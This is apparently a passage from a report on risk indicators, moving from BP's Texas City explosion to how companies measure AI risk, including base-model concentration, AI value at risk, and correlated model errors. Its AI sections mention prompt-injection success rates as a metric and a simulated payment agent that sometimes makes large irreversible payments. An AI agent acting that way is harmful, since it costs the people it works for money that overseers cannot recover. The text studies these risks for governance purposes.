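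The injury rate affected decisions. An executive responsible for safety in BP's refining business told the Chemical Safety Board that leaders had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not because injury rates had improved. The rate was also the only safety measure in the refinery's bonus plan for 2003 and 2004, in which safety counted for 10% and cost for 50%. The federal workplace regulator made a similar mistake by focusing its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

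In 2003, BP's safety staff told a board committee that they would monitor losses of containment and overdue inspections. According to the Baker Panel, their annual report the following year included neither. Staff also combined the refineries' results as they reported them upwards, so senior executives no longer saw Texas City's separately. Unlike UBS's directors, who had needed a total that nobody calculated, BP's directors needed the figure for a single refinery.

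BP knew before the Texas City explosion that injury rates could give a false sense of security. It had acknowledged this to the British safety regulator after three accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000.

In January 2005, consultants who had surveyed 1,080 employees at Texas City reported an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents." The business plan, dated 15 March, warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the head of the refinery told supervisors that safety performance so far that year might be the best ever. The plan's forecast was in line with the refinery's record of 23 worker deaths in 30 years, or one about every 16 months. The rise in losses of containment was better evidence of a possible explosion.

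### Leading and lagging indicators

In safety engineering, lagging indicators record failures that have already happened, such as injuries and losses of containment, while leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, show whether safeguards are still working. The British regulator recommends using both. A refinery could, for example, track the share of relief valves that staff test on schedule and the number that fail to open when needed.

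Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, argued in *Thinking About Process Safety Indicators* (2009) that the distinction between leading and lagging indicators is hard to apply and not especially useful. A gas leak, for example, is a late sign of a corroded pipe but an early sign of an explosion. Hopkins thought it mattered more that hazardous industries develop indicators of process safety at all, and the Texas City explosion supports his view. Seat-belt checks are a leading indicator, but they would not have revealed a faulty gauge, however many were done.

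Nobody reported the most relevant figure, which was how often the liquid in the tower rose above the range of the gauge during startups. This had happened in more than three-quarters of startups over the previous five years, and in nearly half the liquid had stayed there for more than an hour. The readings were in the refinery's computer system, but operators did not report them and managers did not review them.

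### Working back from a loss

Beasley and colleagues recommend that managers find key risk indicators (KRIs) by starting with a loss, working back through the events that led to it, and looking for something they can measure at each step. For a company that fears breaching the terms of a loan, the preceding event might be falling sales, and the root cause might be trouble among its customers. An indicator closer to the root cause should give managers more time to act.

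The table applies this method to Texas City, using facts from the Chemical Safety Board's investigation.

| Step back from the explosion | Possible indicator | What the investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Flammable material leaves the vent system | Earlier incidents in the same system | Eight, of which BP investigated two as safety incidents |
| The tower overfills | Startups in which the level exceeds the gauge's range | More than three-quarters |
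| Operators rely on faulty instruments | Known faults that nobody has repaired before a startup | At least three, including the level gauge |
| Operators are tired and poorly trained | Consecutive days worked, and number of training staff | 29 or more days of 12-hour shifts; central training staff cut from 28 to 8 |

The indicators lower in the table could have given more warning, but they are less specific. Operator fatigue, for example, can lead to many kinds of accident or to none, so a manager who sees only that staff are tired does not know which tower to shut down.

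The chain is also much easier to draw after the explosion. People can work back only from a loss that someone has suffered or imagined. A hazard review at the refinery had dismissed overfilling the tower as not credible, so the reviewers would have had no reason to choose an indicator for it.

Some practitioners recommend starting with controls that have already failed. *Six steps for preventive KRIs*, published by Risk.net, argues that many firms are better placed than they think because they already monitor their controls. At Texas City, this approach would have meant counting the broken instruments. *Key Risk Indicators*, from the accounting firm BDO, similarly recommends reusing existing performance measures for a "quick win". This takes less work, but existing measures can miss serious risks. BP already tracked its injury rate, which did not reflect the risk of an explosion.

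Whether an indicator measures performance or risk also depends on who is using it. The Institute of Operational Risk's *Key Risk Indicators* (2010), guidance from a professional body, gives the example of trades that a bank has not yet confirmed with the other party. The number of unconfirmed trades measures the dealers' performance, because it reflects their errors, but it is a risk indicator for the staff who will settle the trades, because unconfirmed trades are more likely to fail.

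### Thresholds and escalation

An indicator is of little use unless someone has to respond to it. In one of the institute's examples, staff turnover above 20% goes to the operational risk committee, and turnover above 25% goes to the board. The Basel Committee's 2011 principles on operational risk (the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events) also describe pairing indicators with escalation triggers. The *Report on the Peer Review of the Principles for the Sound Management* (2018) describes a central system for a bank's losses, control deficiencies and risk indicators. With these together, staff could check whether an indicator had changed before a loss. Developers of the most capable AI models also use thresholds, based on what a model can do.

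Mastering Risk Management's *Thresholds and Risk Appetite* says a business should base a threshold on the risk it is willing to accept, and calls it poor practice to start from the available data. If a refinery has 400 losses of containment a year and its managers set the limit slightly above that, they have accepted 400 a year without deciding whether that number is safe.

A risk indicator can deserve attention even when its reading looks too good. The textbook's example sets thresholds on both sides of a target of 5. Readings from 4 to 6 are green, and 2, 3 and 7 are amber. BP's figures for its Cherry Point refinery in Washington state showed no overdue inspections in 2002, yet an audit that year found 89 safety valves, 37 tanks and 81 pressure vessels past their inspection dates. Staff may have cleared this backlog by year-end, but the panel's consultants later found more overdue inspections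 there, and the panel questioned the data.

### Testing an indicator against rare losses

Beasley and colleagues advise companies to keep checking whether each indicator predicts anything. They illustrate their method with hypothetical companies and do not report how often indicators chosen this way have preceded losses. The NC State ERM Initiative's *The Art & Science of Key Risk Indicators* describes practice at five large companies and stresses good data and support from business managers. Such accounts help a company set up indicators, but testing whether those indicators predict losses requires a record of readings and later losses.

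Chernobai, Jorion and Yu came closer to a test in *The Determinants of Operational Risk in U.S. Financial Institutions* (2011). They studied publicly reported losses between 1980 and 2005 and traced most of them to failures of internal control. The firms that suffered losses tended to be younger and more complex, and their chief executives had larger bonuses and stock options relative to salary. These characteristics could help a regulator decide which firms to examine, but they change too slowly to help a board decide when to act. The study also could not include losses that firms kept private.

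A single company has a harder problem because the worst losses are rare. Suppose a refinery has a major explosion once every 50 years on average. There is an 82% chance that it will have none in ten years, which would leave its managers with nothing to compare with the indicator. Even over 50 years, there is a 36% chance of none.

An explosion after a red reading is still only weak evidence that the indicator works. A useless indicator that is red one year in five has a 20% chance of being red before any given explosion. Three correct warnings out of three would be much stronger evidence, because a useless indicator would have only a 0.8% chance of producing them, but one refinery would take about 150 years to have three explosions. A group of 100 similar refineries would have three in about 18 months, and they could pool their results if they all measured the indicator in the same way.

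Even a good indicator would produce many false alarms. Suppose it is red before 80% of explosions and in 20% of the years without one. In 1,000 years of operation across many refineries, there would be about 20 explosions, and the indicator would be red before 16 of them. It would also be red in 196 years with no explosion, or about 12 false alarms for every correct warning.

Managers might reasonably lose patience with such an indicator, but it could still be worth having. If checking the unit after each red reading cost $10 million and always prevented the explosion, the company would spend about $130 million to avoid a loss of $1.5 billion. However, the managers who pay for the checks may not be the ones who would be in charge when the explosion happened. At Texas City, consultants noted that managers found it more acceptable to save money on equipment because the consequences might come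 "on someone else's watch".

Engineers can avoid part of the problem by testing the indicator against more frequent events. Texas City had 1,499 losses of containment in three years, enough to check whether overdue inspections or broken gauges predicted them. Engineers would still have to show that the same failures lead to explosions, because most leaks are small and the Baker Panel pointed out that major accidents often have unrelated causes.

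BP's refinery in Toledo, Ohio, shows how hard it is to say whether a warning was correct. It had 99 losses of containment in 2005, while the three other refineries besides Texas City had no more than 17 each. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Investigation Digest* (2025) refers to a fatal release and fire at Toledo in 2022. The 2005 count shouldn't be treated as a successful prediction of an accident 17 years later, since managers, equipment and even ownership may change in that time.

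### Three criticisms of indicators

Goodhart's law holds that a statistical relationship tends to break down once people use it for control. Suppose low injury rates usually accompany good safety management. If a refinery pays bonuses for a low rate, staff may stop reporting minor injuries, and the rate will fall without safety improving. A 2004 internal audit at BP warned that the way managers reacted to results could lead staff to stop reporting openly. JPMorgan's traders got back within a limit by changing the model.

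But rewards can also encourage useful work. Texas City's process-safety manager said that the closure of action items had fallen since 2003, when BP removed this measure from the bonus formula. BP may have needed to reward more of the right measures rather than stop rewarding them. However, staff can close an action item without repairing the equipment, so practitioners usually recommend independent checks. The Institute of Operational Risk wants internal auditors to verify how a company selects and calculates its indicators, and a later edition of its guidance includes a section on validating them after the event.

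Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued in *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004) that organisations increasingly manage the risk to their own reputations and document their procedures partly to defend themselves if something goes wrong. A display of good process can then distract from the danger itself. At Texas City, staff ticked off a review of where to put the trailers without doing any significant hazard analysis. They also ticked off startup steps that nobody had completed, and marked an outdated procedure as current.

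A practitioner could reply that the falsehoods in these records are no reason to stop keeping records. Consistent records allow a company to compare one year with another, and they allowed investigators to reconstruct what had happened. These benefits justify keeping records, but not tracking every indicator. According to Mastering Operational Risk's *Indicators*, it is common for a firm to track hundreds of indicators and try to run the business on all of them. A board could ask what anyone did the last time each indicator turned red, and drop the indicators that prompted no action.

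Red, amber and green ratings also hide changes within a colour, as they did for the imaginary mortgage desk. Suppose BP had rated refineries green for fewer than 500 losses of containment a year and amber for 500 to 699. Texas City would have stayed green from 2002 to 2003 even though its count rose 24%, from 399 to 493. In 2004 it would have turned amber, the same colour as a refinery that had held steady at 510 for years.

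The sample board report in the guidance by Beasley and colleagues partly solves this problem. It gives a trend beside each colour and plots monthly figures for the two red indicators. Directors can see that a green indicator is getting worse, but not that it is one step from amber. Plotting the most important indicators whatever their colour would solve this but make the report longer.

### Five tests for an indicator

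The table sets out five tests that a board can apply to any risk indicator, and compares two of BP's measures.

| Test | What the indicator needs | Injury rate | Losses of containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal link | A known connection with the loss | Weak, since most injuries have other causes | Strong, since fuel usually escapes before it explodes |
| Lead time | A change early enough for someone to act | None for a first explosion | At least two years at Texas City |
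| Coverage | All the important ways the loss could happen | Leaves out the condition of equipment | Leaves out overfilled towers that did not leak |
| Resistance to manipulation | No easy way to improve the figure without reducing the risk | Staff can leave injuries unreported | Staff can leave small leaks unreported |
| Ability to be summed | The same definition everywhere, so that managers can add the parts and separate them again | Good | Good if every site counts the same size of leak |

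The injury rate does best on the last test, which helps explain its popularity. Regulators had defined it, every site calculated it, and executives could use it to compare refineries. Those advantages did not make up for its weak connection with explosions. A board is unlikely to find one indicator that passes all five tests, so it needs several with different weaknesses.

The same tests apply to AI metrics. A company that reports how many employees have completed AI training needs evidence that the training prevents the failures it worries about. A team that chooses the test questions for its own chatbot can raise the score by choosing easier ones. A low error rate on ordinary questions does not measure the risk that the underlying model will become unavailable.

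When risk accumulates, the most important qualities in an indicator are its lead time and whether it can be summed. In the earlier example, a company approved forty AI tools, thirty of which ran on the same model. Complaints would rise only after the model failed, but the number of daily tasks that depended on it would have risen with each of those thirty approvals.

Such figures can be added together only if everyone counts the same thing. BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, counted overdue pipe inspections in two ways. Between 2003 and 2004, the number of overdue piping systems nearly doubled, from 442 to 881, while the number of overdue measuring points fell by 12%, from 68,164 to 60,030. Toledo counted only points and the refinery in Carson, California, counted only systems, so a total for all the refineries would have meant very little. A company will have the same problem if one department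 reports the share of its chatbot's answers that are wrong and another reports the share of conversations with at least one wrong answer. It can add up the daily tasks that run on each model across both departments if they define a task the same way.

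## The metrics companies are advised to use for their AI systems

Regulators, standards bodies, law firms and consultancies now advise companies on how to report AI risk. Official guidance mostly lists what a company should have in place, such as an inventory of its AI systems, so boards have to rely largely on advisers for specific numbers. Some of these advisers also sell the software that produces the numbers.

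### What regulators and advisers recommend

In October 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank, issued AI guidelines for all financial institutions. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), MAS expects firms to set out who is accountable for AI risks and to manage those risks throughout a system's life. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reported that firms also remain accountable for third-party AI in their services. The oversight requirements take effect in October 2027 and the life-cycle controls a year later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*.

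Mondaq's *Navigating AI Risk Management in Financial Institutions in Singapore* describes an earlier draft that made boards and senior managers responsible for keeping an inventory of AI systems, assessing how material each one is, and keeping AI use within the firm's risk appetite. Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook* summarises the consortium's handbook, which also asks firms to improve how they assess AI vendors. Firms need an inventory because nobody can trace the model behind a system that isn't on it.

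Two widely used standards are similarly general. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, emphasises gathering evidence continuously rather than occasionally. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, point out that such frameworks don't provide a way to estimate risk from a system's behaviour.

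*AI Governance and Risk Management*, a March 2026 guide for banks from the consultancy IBM Promontory, is much more specific. The guide also advertises IBM's services and software. Its suggested risk indicators include the hallucination rate, which is how often a model presents something false as fact, and the success rate of prompt injections, which are inputs that trick a model into following an attacker's instructions. It also advises banks to monitor drift, meaning changes in a system's behaviour after launch, and the share of important models that a qualified reviewer has validated. Finally, it recommends limits on dependence on any one vendor.

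Within 90 days, a bank following the guide would have a weekly dashboard of four to six indicators. The guide's examples are suspected hallucinations, attempted prompt injections, detections of personal data, and the share of important models that keep logs. None of these depends on how many systems are built on the same foundation model. The dashboard goes to a management committee, while the board receives periodic reports on incidents and on how material the bank's AI uses are.

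IBM Promontory advises banks to govern AI by use case rather than by model. This makes sense for most decisions, since the same model can do more harm deciding who gets a loan than summarising internal memos. But reviewing use cases one at a time can hide that several rely on the same model, much as UBS's approvals of single CDOs hid its total exposure.

The guide does offer a remedy, which is at least partly look-through. It tells banks to keep a live map of the models, vendors and data connections that their systems depend on, and to use it to work out what an outage would affect. Its stress scenarios also include the loss of a supplier's foundation model.

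In *Three AI risks your board may be missing*, Haslam (2025), of the insurance broker and consultancy WTW, warns that a company's many vendors may all rely on the same few foundation models, and suggests that companies ask about this when they vet suppliers. They may struggle to get an answer because, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's advice to boards, *Managing AI Risk* (2026), vendors often add third-party AI to their products without customers knowing. The firm recommends that boards require technical documentation from vendors and regular reports on the high-risk ones, covering matters such as security incidents and contract negotiations.

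None of the three gives directors a number for how much their company depends on each base model, though IBM Promontory's map would contain the data needed to calculate one.

### Testing the usual metrics

The table applies the five tests from the Texas City case to the metrics a board is likely to see, and also includes the number of systems built on each base model.

| Metric | Link to the loss | Warning before the loss | What it leaves out | How it can improve without less risk | Can managers add it up? |
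|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems in each risk tier | Weak | Yes, as approvals accumulate | What the systems share | Owners describe systems as low-risk | Yes |
| Share of systems assessed | Depends on the assessment | Yes | Risks that cross systems | Reviewers do quicker assessments | Yes |
| Incidents | Strong | Only if small failures come first | Failures nobody notices | Staff stop reporting | If everyone uses one definition |
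| Error and hallucination rates | Strong for wrong answers | If accuracy falls gradually | Outages | Staff choose easier questions | Rarely, since tasks differ |
| Drift | Moderate | If the change is gradual | Faults present since launch | Staff reset the baseline | Rarely |
| Prompt-injection tests | Strong for attacks | For known attacks | New attacks | Testers repeat old attacks | If every system faces the same tests |
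| Overdue fixes | Depends on the fault | Yes | Faults nobody has found | Staff close items without repairs | Yes, but fixes differ in importance |
| Systems per vendor | Moderate | Yes | Models behind the vendors | Staff buy one model through several vendors | Yes |
| Systems per base model | Strong for shared failures | Yes | Shared clouds and data; mistakes that different models have in common | Staff add trivial systems on other models | Yes |

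If a company moved all its systems onto one base model and kept the same vendors, the first eight rows could look the same as before once staff had retested the systems.

Many of these metrics are still worth having, because they measure other risks. Haslam describes a system that works very well at launch, so staff come to trust it and stop checking. When market conditions change, its accuracy falls and nobody notices. A monthly error rate could reveal the drop, as long as staff draw the test questions from recent work.

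Dashboards usually give too little context for some of these numbers. If testers try 200 prompt injections and none succeeds, the dashboard may report a success rate of 0%, but the results only show, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is below about 1.5%. If attackers made 10,000 similar attempts in a month, up to about 150 could succeed. Attackers, unlike testers, can also keep changing their method until something works.

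Estimates that multiply averages can also be misleading. For stress tests, IBM Promontory suggests multiplying the hallucination rate by the number of users and the average cost of fixing a mistake, then varying the assumptions. Nagaraj and Lee simulated a customer-service AI agent, a system that can take actions such as making payments, in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026). When they multiplied the average likelihood, severity and reach of its harmful actions, they got an expected loss of $838 per session. The average loss in the simulation was actually $1,775, because all three factors rose together during an attack. A bank can avoid this error by varying its assumptions together instead of one at a time.

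### An example firm with 40 systems

The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a common measure of concentration, is the sum of the vendors' squared shares. It equals 1 if one vendor provides everything and falls towards zero as the number of equal vendors grows. For a firm with 40 AI systems, four from each of ten vendors, the index of vendor concentration is 10 × 0.1², or 0.10.

The firm then finds out which base models the vendors use. One model supports 28 of the systems, another supports eight and a third supports four, so the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%. The index is now 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54, which is equivalent to fewer than two equal suppliers, although the firm seemed to have ten. A rule limiting each vendor to 25% of systems would not have detected this.

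Now suppose each system could lose $1 million more than expected in a bad year. The total depends on which systems have bad years together. If their losses are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the total grows with the square root of the number of systems.

| Systems that fail together | Calculation, in $ million | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | √40 | $6.3 million |
| The four from each vendor | √(10 × 4²) | $12.6 million |
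| Those on the same base model | √(28² + 8² + 4²) | $29.4 million |
| All 40 | 40 | $40 million |

Multiplying $40 million by the square root of the concentration index also gives the two middle totals. A board can therefore see how look-through affects the estimated loss in this case. Replacing an index of 0.10 with one of 0.54 raises it from $12.6 million to $29.4 million, although the systems and their individual estimates haven't changed.

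The square-root rule is only approximate for AI failures, which are more likely to be rare and sudden than to follow a bell curve. Suppose instead that each system has a 2% chance a year of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing. The firm's 99% VaR would then be $3 million if the systems failed independently, $28 million if those on the same base model failed together, and $40 million if they all failed together. The square-root rule gives more than twice the $3 million figure for independent failures, but nearly the same figures for shared ones.

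The index has a serious weakness as a measure of accumulating risk, because it depends only on shares. If the firm doubles to 80 systems in the same proportions, the index stays at 0.54 while 56 systems depend on the largest model instead of 28. The index can even improve as the exposure grows. If the firm adds two systems on the largest model and 12 minor ones on the smallest, the index falls from 0.54 to 0.42, although a failure of the largest model would now affect 30 systems. A report should therefore give the number of systems on each model beside the index. Preferably, it should also give the amount the firm could lose if that model failed, because a count treats a tool that drafts memos the same as one that approves payments.

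Some vendors may refuse to say which model they use. If three of the firm's ten vendors don't answer, the firm will know the models behind only 28 of its 40 systems. If 20 of those 28 use the largest model, the true number is between 20 and 32, or 50% to 80% of the firm's systems. Directors can act on that range, and it gives the firm a reason to press the three vendors.

Knowing the base models also changes how a board should read the other metrics. Nagaraj and Lee recommend that a company revalidate a system whenever its base model changes version. Suppose the example firm has assessed all 40 systems, and then the developer of the base model used by 28 of them releases an update. Under that rule, the share with a current assessment immediately falls from 100% to 30%. If each new assessment takes one reviewer five working days, four reviewers would need seven weeks to finish all 28.

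### AI value at risk

Several researchers have proposed a single figure for AI risk. Enríquez (2025), in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*, wants companies to replace checklists and coloured risk matrices with monetary estimates. The method uses FAIR, a cybersecurity model that multiplies how often a harmful event happens by how much it costs. Poor accuracy lowers an AI system's resistance to attack, and fines for privacy violations or discrimination increase the cost.

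In Enríquez's example, criminals tamper with the data behind a decision-making system so that it favours men over women. They try between one and ten times a year, most likely five, and almost always overcome the system's defences. Each success costs $1,000 to $8,000 in lost productivity and usually leads to fines of $4,000 to $14,000. A standard formula that Enríquez cites gives the most likely value four times the weight of each extreme, which works out to about 5.2 attacks a year at $10,800 each, or $56,000. Enríquez simulated 1,000 years and got an average annual loss of $55,884.

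The last step is harder to defend. Enríquez considered the simulated results unstable near the extremes, so he removed the lowest and highest 10% before taking the 95th percentile of the rest. That gave an AI value at risk of $81,589. But the 95th percentile of the middle 80% is only the 86th percentile of all the results, so losses would exceed the figure in about one year in seven. A director who saw "95%" would expect one in 20. Running more simulations would have made the extremes more stable without removing the worst years, which the board most needs to know about.

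The figure covers one scenario in one system, and the method doesn't include a way to combine figures across systems. If the example firm calculated it for all 40 systems, it would have to decide whether to add the results or assume that some would offset each other. The method has the advantage of using dollars, which managers can add. It also makes managers write down their assumptions, though one who wants a lower figure can easily choose milder assumptions.

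### CENTRY and its risk budgets

Banerjee and Raju's CENTRY model estimates risk continuously while a system runs. It divides the risk into three parts, from the system's data, hardware and model, and gives each part a budget. The total must satisfy

data risk + hardware risk + model risk ≤ data budget + hardware budget + model budget.

CENTRY can't observe these risks directly, so it infers them from what the system does. It predicts the system's next response, measures how unlikely the actual response was, and updates its estimate of where any problem comes from. If a part exceeds its budget, CENTRY restricts the system.

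Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that gives clinicians information about medicines. CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer and 4% to a confident one, so it flags the answer as surprising when the assistant confidently replies that a combination of drugs needs no special monitoring. It then puts the probability of a raised data risk at 0.977, above the limit of 0.3, while the hardware and model stay within their limits. From then on, the assistant can give a confident answer only if two approved sources agree. The numbers are illustrative, and Banerjee and Raju have not yet tested CENTRY on a real system.

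A combined budget lets one part use what another has left over. Suppose each part has a budget of 10, and the risks are 18 for data, 4 for hardware and 3 for the model. The total of 25 is within the combined budget of 30, even though the data risk is almost twice its own limit. Banerjee and Raju therefore also require each part to stay within its own budget.

Separate budgets don't help with dependence between systems, because CENTRY monitors one system at a time. At the example firm, 28 systems could each have a model risk just below the limit, and the method wouldn't add them up. It also treats the three parts as evolving separately, without modelling how a fault in one might affect another. If a developer withdrew a model without notice, the system's earlier behaviour would give no warning. But if the model ratings of all 28 systems rose in the same week, someone comparing them might suspect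 a shared fault. Banerjee and Raju suggest future versions could exchange their estimates.

### No credit for diversification

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board but write in a personal capacity, published a rule in August 2026 for AI agents that share a base model. Under this rule, a company would give the agents no credit for diversification and add up their risks in full, as though they always failed together.

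Under this rule, the example firm would count $28 million for its largest model. If the firm assumed that all its systems were independent, buying a 41st system on that model would raise the total from √40 to √41 million dollars, or by only about $79,000. Under Nagaraj and Lee's rule, the purchase would add the full $1 million, so a committee that approves systems one at a time would see the accumulating risk in every decision.

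Nagaraj and Lee's simulation gave less extreme results than the rule. It calculated the 99% value at risk for a single agent and for each agent in a group of 256.

| | 99% VaR per agent | Total for 256 agents |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's figure, added up in full | $2,245 | $575,000 |
| 256 agents sharing a base model | $782 | $200,000 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 | $39,000 |

The agents that shared a model needed about five times as much as independent ones, but only 35% of the full sum. The simulation assumed a correlation of 0.55 between the triggers of their failures, while the rule assumes a correlation close to one. The results support greatly reducing the credit for diversification, but not removing it. Nagaraj and Lee also chose the 0.55 for illustration, and they describe setting such values from real data as the main open problem.

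The stricter rule still has a practical advantage. It doesn't require anyone to estimate a correlation, so nobody can lower the total by choosing a convenient one. Caps on face value had the same advantage at banks. The drawback is that a company gets no credit for differences between its systems that reduce its risk. An outage would stop all 28 systems, but if the model misread a certain kind of invoice, only the systems that handle invoices would be affected. A company might also move half its systems to another base model and claim full credit for the change, although the two models could make many of the same mistakes.

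The simulation also shows why tests of individual systems can miss this risk. Nagaraj and Lee set limits on the harm an agent could do in a single session, then raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.80. The agents stayed within every limit, because correlation affects how many agents fail together, not how badly each one behaves. Nagaraj and Lee recommend separate limits for the whole group.

In another test, they added human review and ways to reverse the agent's actions. The 99% VaR fell below the $2,500 limit, but the expected shortfall never did, because the agent occasionally made large payments that it couldn't take back. They conclude that a company has to prevent irreversible actions in advance, for example by denying an agent permission to make such payments. Their formal proof partly relies on the assumption that reviewers can't intercept these actions at all. A company that holds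 large payments until a person approves them would have a better chance of keeping the expected shortfall below the limit.

### No common unit and little loss history

Banks could at least measure their mortgage bonds in dollars, but AI systems have no equally natural unit. Even if every department defined a task the same way, counting tasks could be misleading, because a single wrong payment might matter more than a million harmless conversations.

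A company can measure some of its AI risk in dollars by estimating what it would lose if each system failed for a day, as the imaginary company with forty approved tools did. This works well for outages but less well for leaked personal data or unfair decisions, which harm people outside the company. For this reason, Nagaraj and Lee keep financial, data and compliance harms separate and let a senior committee decide whether to accept more of one in return for less of another. Even without an agreed dollar total, a board could still track the number of daily tasks that run on each base model.

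Companies also have few past losses from which to estimate future ones, so they can't check their estimates. In Enríquez's example, nobody knows from experience whether criminals would attack five times a year or fifty. A company with no loss history may at least be less likely to trust a precise figure than the banks were, since they relied on misleading price histories.

Public company reports rarely describe harm caused by AI. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used an AI model to classify what 1,362 listed British companies had written about AI in 9,821 annual reports since 2020. The model identified seven reports as possibly describing actual harm. When Jaworski and Sutton read the passages, they found that only four reports described an incident that AI had caused. They think this mostly reflects where companies report incidents, not how often incidents happen.

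The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. But only 4.3% of the 2025 reports gave information that Jaworski and Sutton considered substantive, which meant explaining how the harm could happen and naming specific controls, systems or targets. Most of the others named an area of concern, such as regulation, without saying what the company was doing about it.

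The reports contain even less about dependence on providers. About 12% of those from 2025 mentioned AI risks from third parties or supply chains, and 19% mentioned an AI vendor. Companies most often named Microsoft (98 reports), Google (47), Amazon (42) and OpenAI (38). Another 65 reports referred to an outside provider without naming it. These counts are rough because, in a validation test, about a third of the passages that the software labelled as mentioning a vendor did not mention one, and because some companies filed more than one version of the same report.

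Even exact counts would show which vendors companies use, but not which base models. Microsoft has built many of its AI products on OpenAI's models, so if one company lists Microsoft as a vendor and another lists OpenAI, an investor can't tell whether both companies depend on the same model. The companies' directors may know more, because annual reports leave out much of what boards see.

For financial years starting in 2026 or later, the UK Corporate Governance Code asks boards to declare whether their most important internal controls have worked. Jaworski and Sutton think this could lead companies to make more concrete statements about AI, although the provision doesn't directly govern how much detail they give about their risks. It also doesn't apply to companies on AIM, London's market for smaller firms, where only 6.4% of the 2025 reports mentioned AI as a risk.

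## Correlated errors among AI models

In a bad year, the example firm could lose $6.3 million if its 40 systems failed independently and $40 million if they all failed together. Nagaraj and Lee had to assume a correlation to place a company between those extremes. Other researchers have begun to measure how often different AI models make the same mistakes, and their results suggest that a firm's risk can stay concentrated even after it spreads its systems over several base models.

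### Why adding systems stops helping

Suppose each of the firm's 40 systems fails on 5% of working days. A system scores 1 on a day when it fails and 0 otherwise, so the variance of its score, σ², is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. The correlation between two systems' scores, ρ, is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same days.

The variance of the total across N systems is the sum of N terms of σ², one for each system, and N(N − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each system paired with each other system. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average, which here is the share of systems that fail on a given day:

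variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Adding systems shrinks the first term but has no effect on the second, which doesn't contain N. The failing share has a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points with ρ = 0 and 12.3 points with an assumed ρ of 0.3. At ρ = 0.3, doubling the number of systems from 40 to 80 would lower the standard deviation only to 12.1 points, and no number of systems could bring it below 11.9.

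This can also be expressed as the effective number of independent systems, N/[1 + (N − 1)ρ], which for the firm is 40/12.7, or about three. The dashboard shows an average failure rate of 5% whether the firm has the equivalent of 40 independent systems or three.

Even the correlation doesn't determine how bad the worst day will be. For example, 40 systems could have an average failure rate of 5% and a correlation of about 0.3 in two different ways. On one day in ten, each system could have a 41% chance of failing, with a 1% chance on other days. Or all 40 could fail together on about one day in 64, with each having a 3.5% chance of failing on the rest.

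| | Independent | Frequent partial failures | Rare total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share failing | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Correlation | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Standard deviation | 3.4 points | 12.3 points | 12.3 points |
| Systems failing on the worst day of a typical year | 7 | 22 | 40 |

A board that receives a measured correlation therefore still needs a stress test of the day on which everything fails.

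### Where the theory came from

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan published a model of two employers who each fill one job. Each can rank the candidates by its own method or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under some conditions, each employer does better with the shared algorithm whatever the other does, yet together they hire worse candidates than if both had kept their own methods. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, explain that independent decision-makers can bring more information to the choice. When both use the shared ranking, the second employer hires the next candidate on the same list, so a mistake in the ranking can affect both hires.

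In 2022, Bommasani and colleagues introduced a measure of outcome homogenisation, the extent to which separate systems reject the same people. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) reports that the 2022 results support the idea that systems built from shared components fail the same people.

### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers encountered this problem much earlier. They hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail on different inputs, so that a majority vote among three versions could correct a mistake in one. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this by having 27 programmers each write a missile-defence program without consulting the others. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

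Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed an entry test. They ran those 48 on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

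Most of the faulty programs shared one geometrical mistake. The specification required each program to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger when the points lie nearly in a line. Models from different companies made this same error in programs written in different languages.

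Ron and colleagues also calculated what would happen if three programs voted, for all 17,296 possible groups of three.

| Failures per million inputs | One program | Majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 387 | 131 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Worst | 10,469 | 419 |

Voting eliminated mistakes that only one program made, including those of the program that failed 10,469 times. It could not correct a mistake that two of the three voters shared. The 5,452 groups that failed at least once averaged 416 failures each, so nearly all of them did about as badly as the worst group. Ron and colleagues conclude that voting is useful, and the averages support them, but voting would have given a buyer almost no protection against the shared error. The experiment used only one specification, and each combination produced only one program.

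*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test, in which twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. After programs that failed basic checks were discarded, 66% of pairs failed on the same tests significantly more often than chance would explain. The figure was higher, at 72%, on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. Ordinary test questions rarely include such cases.

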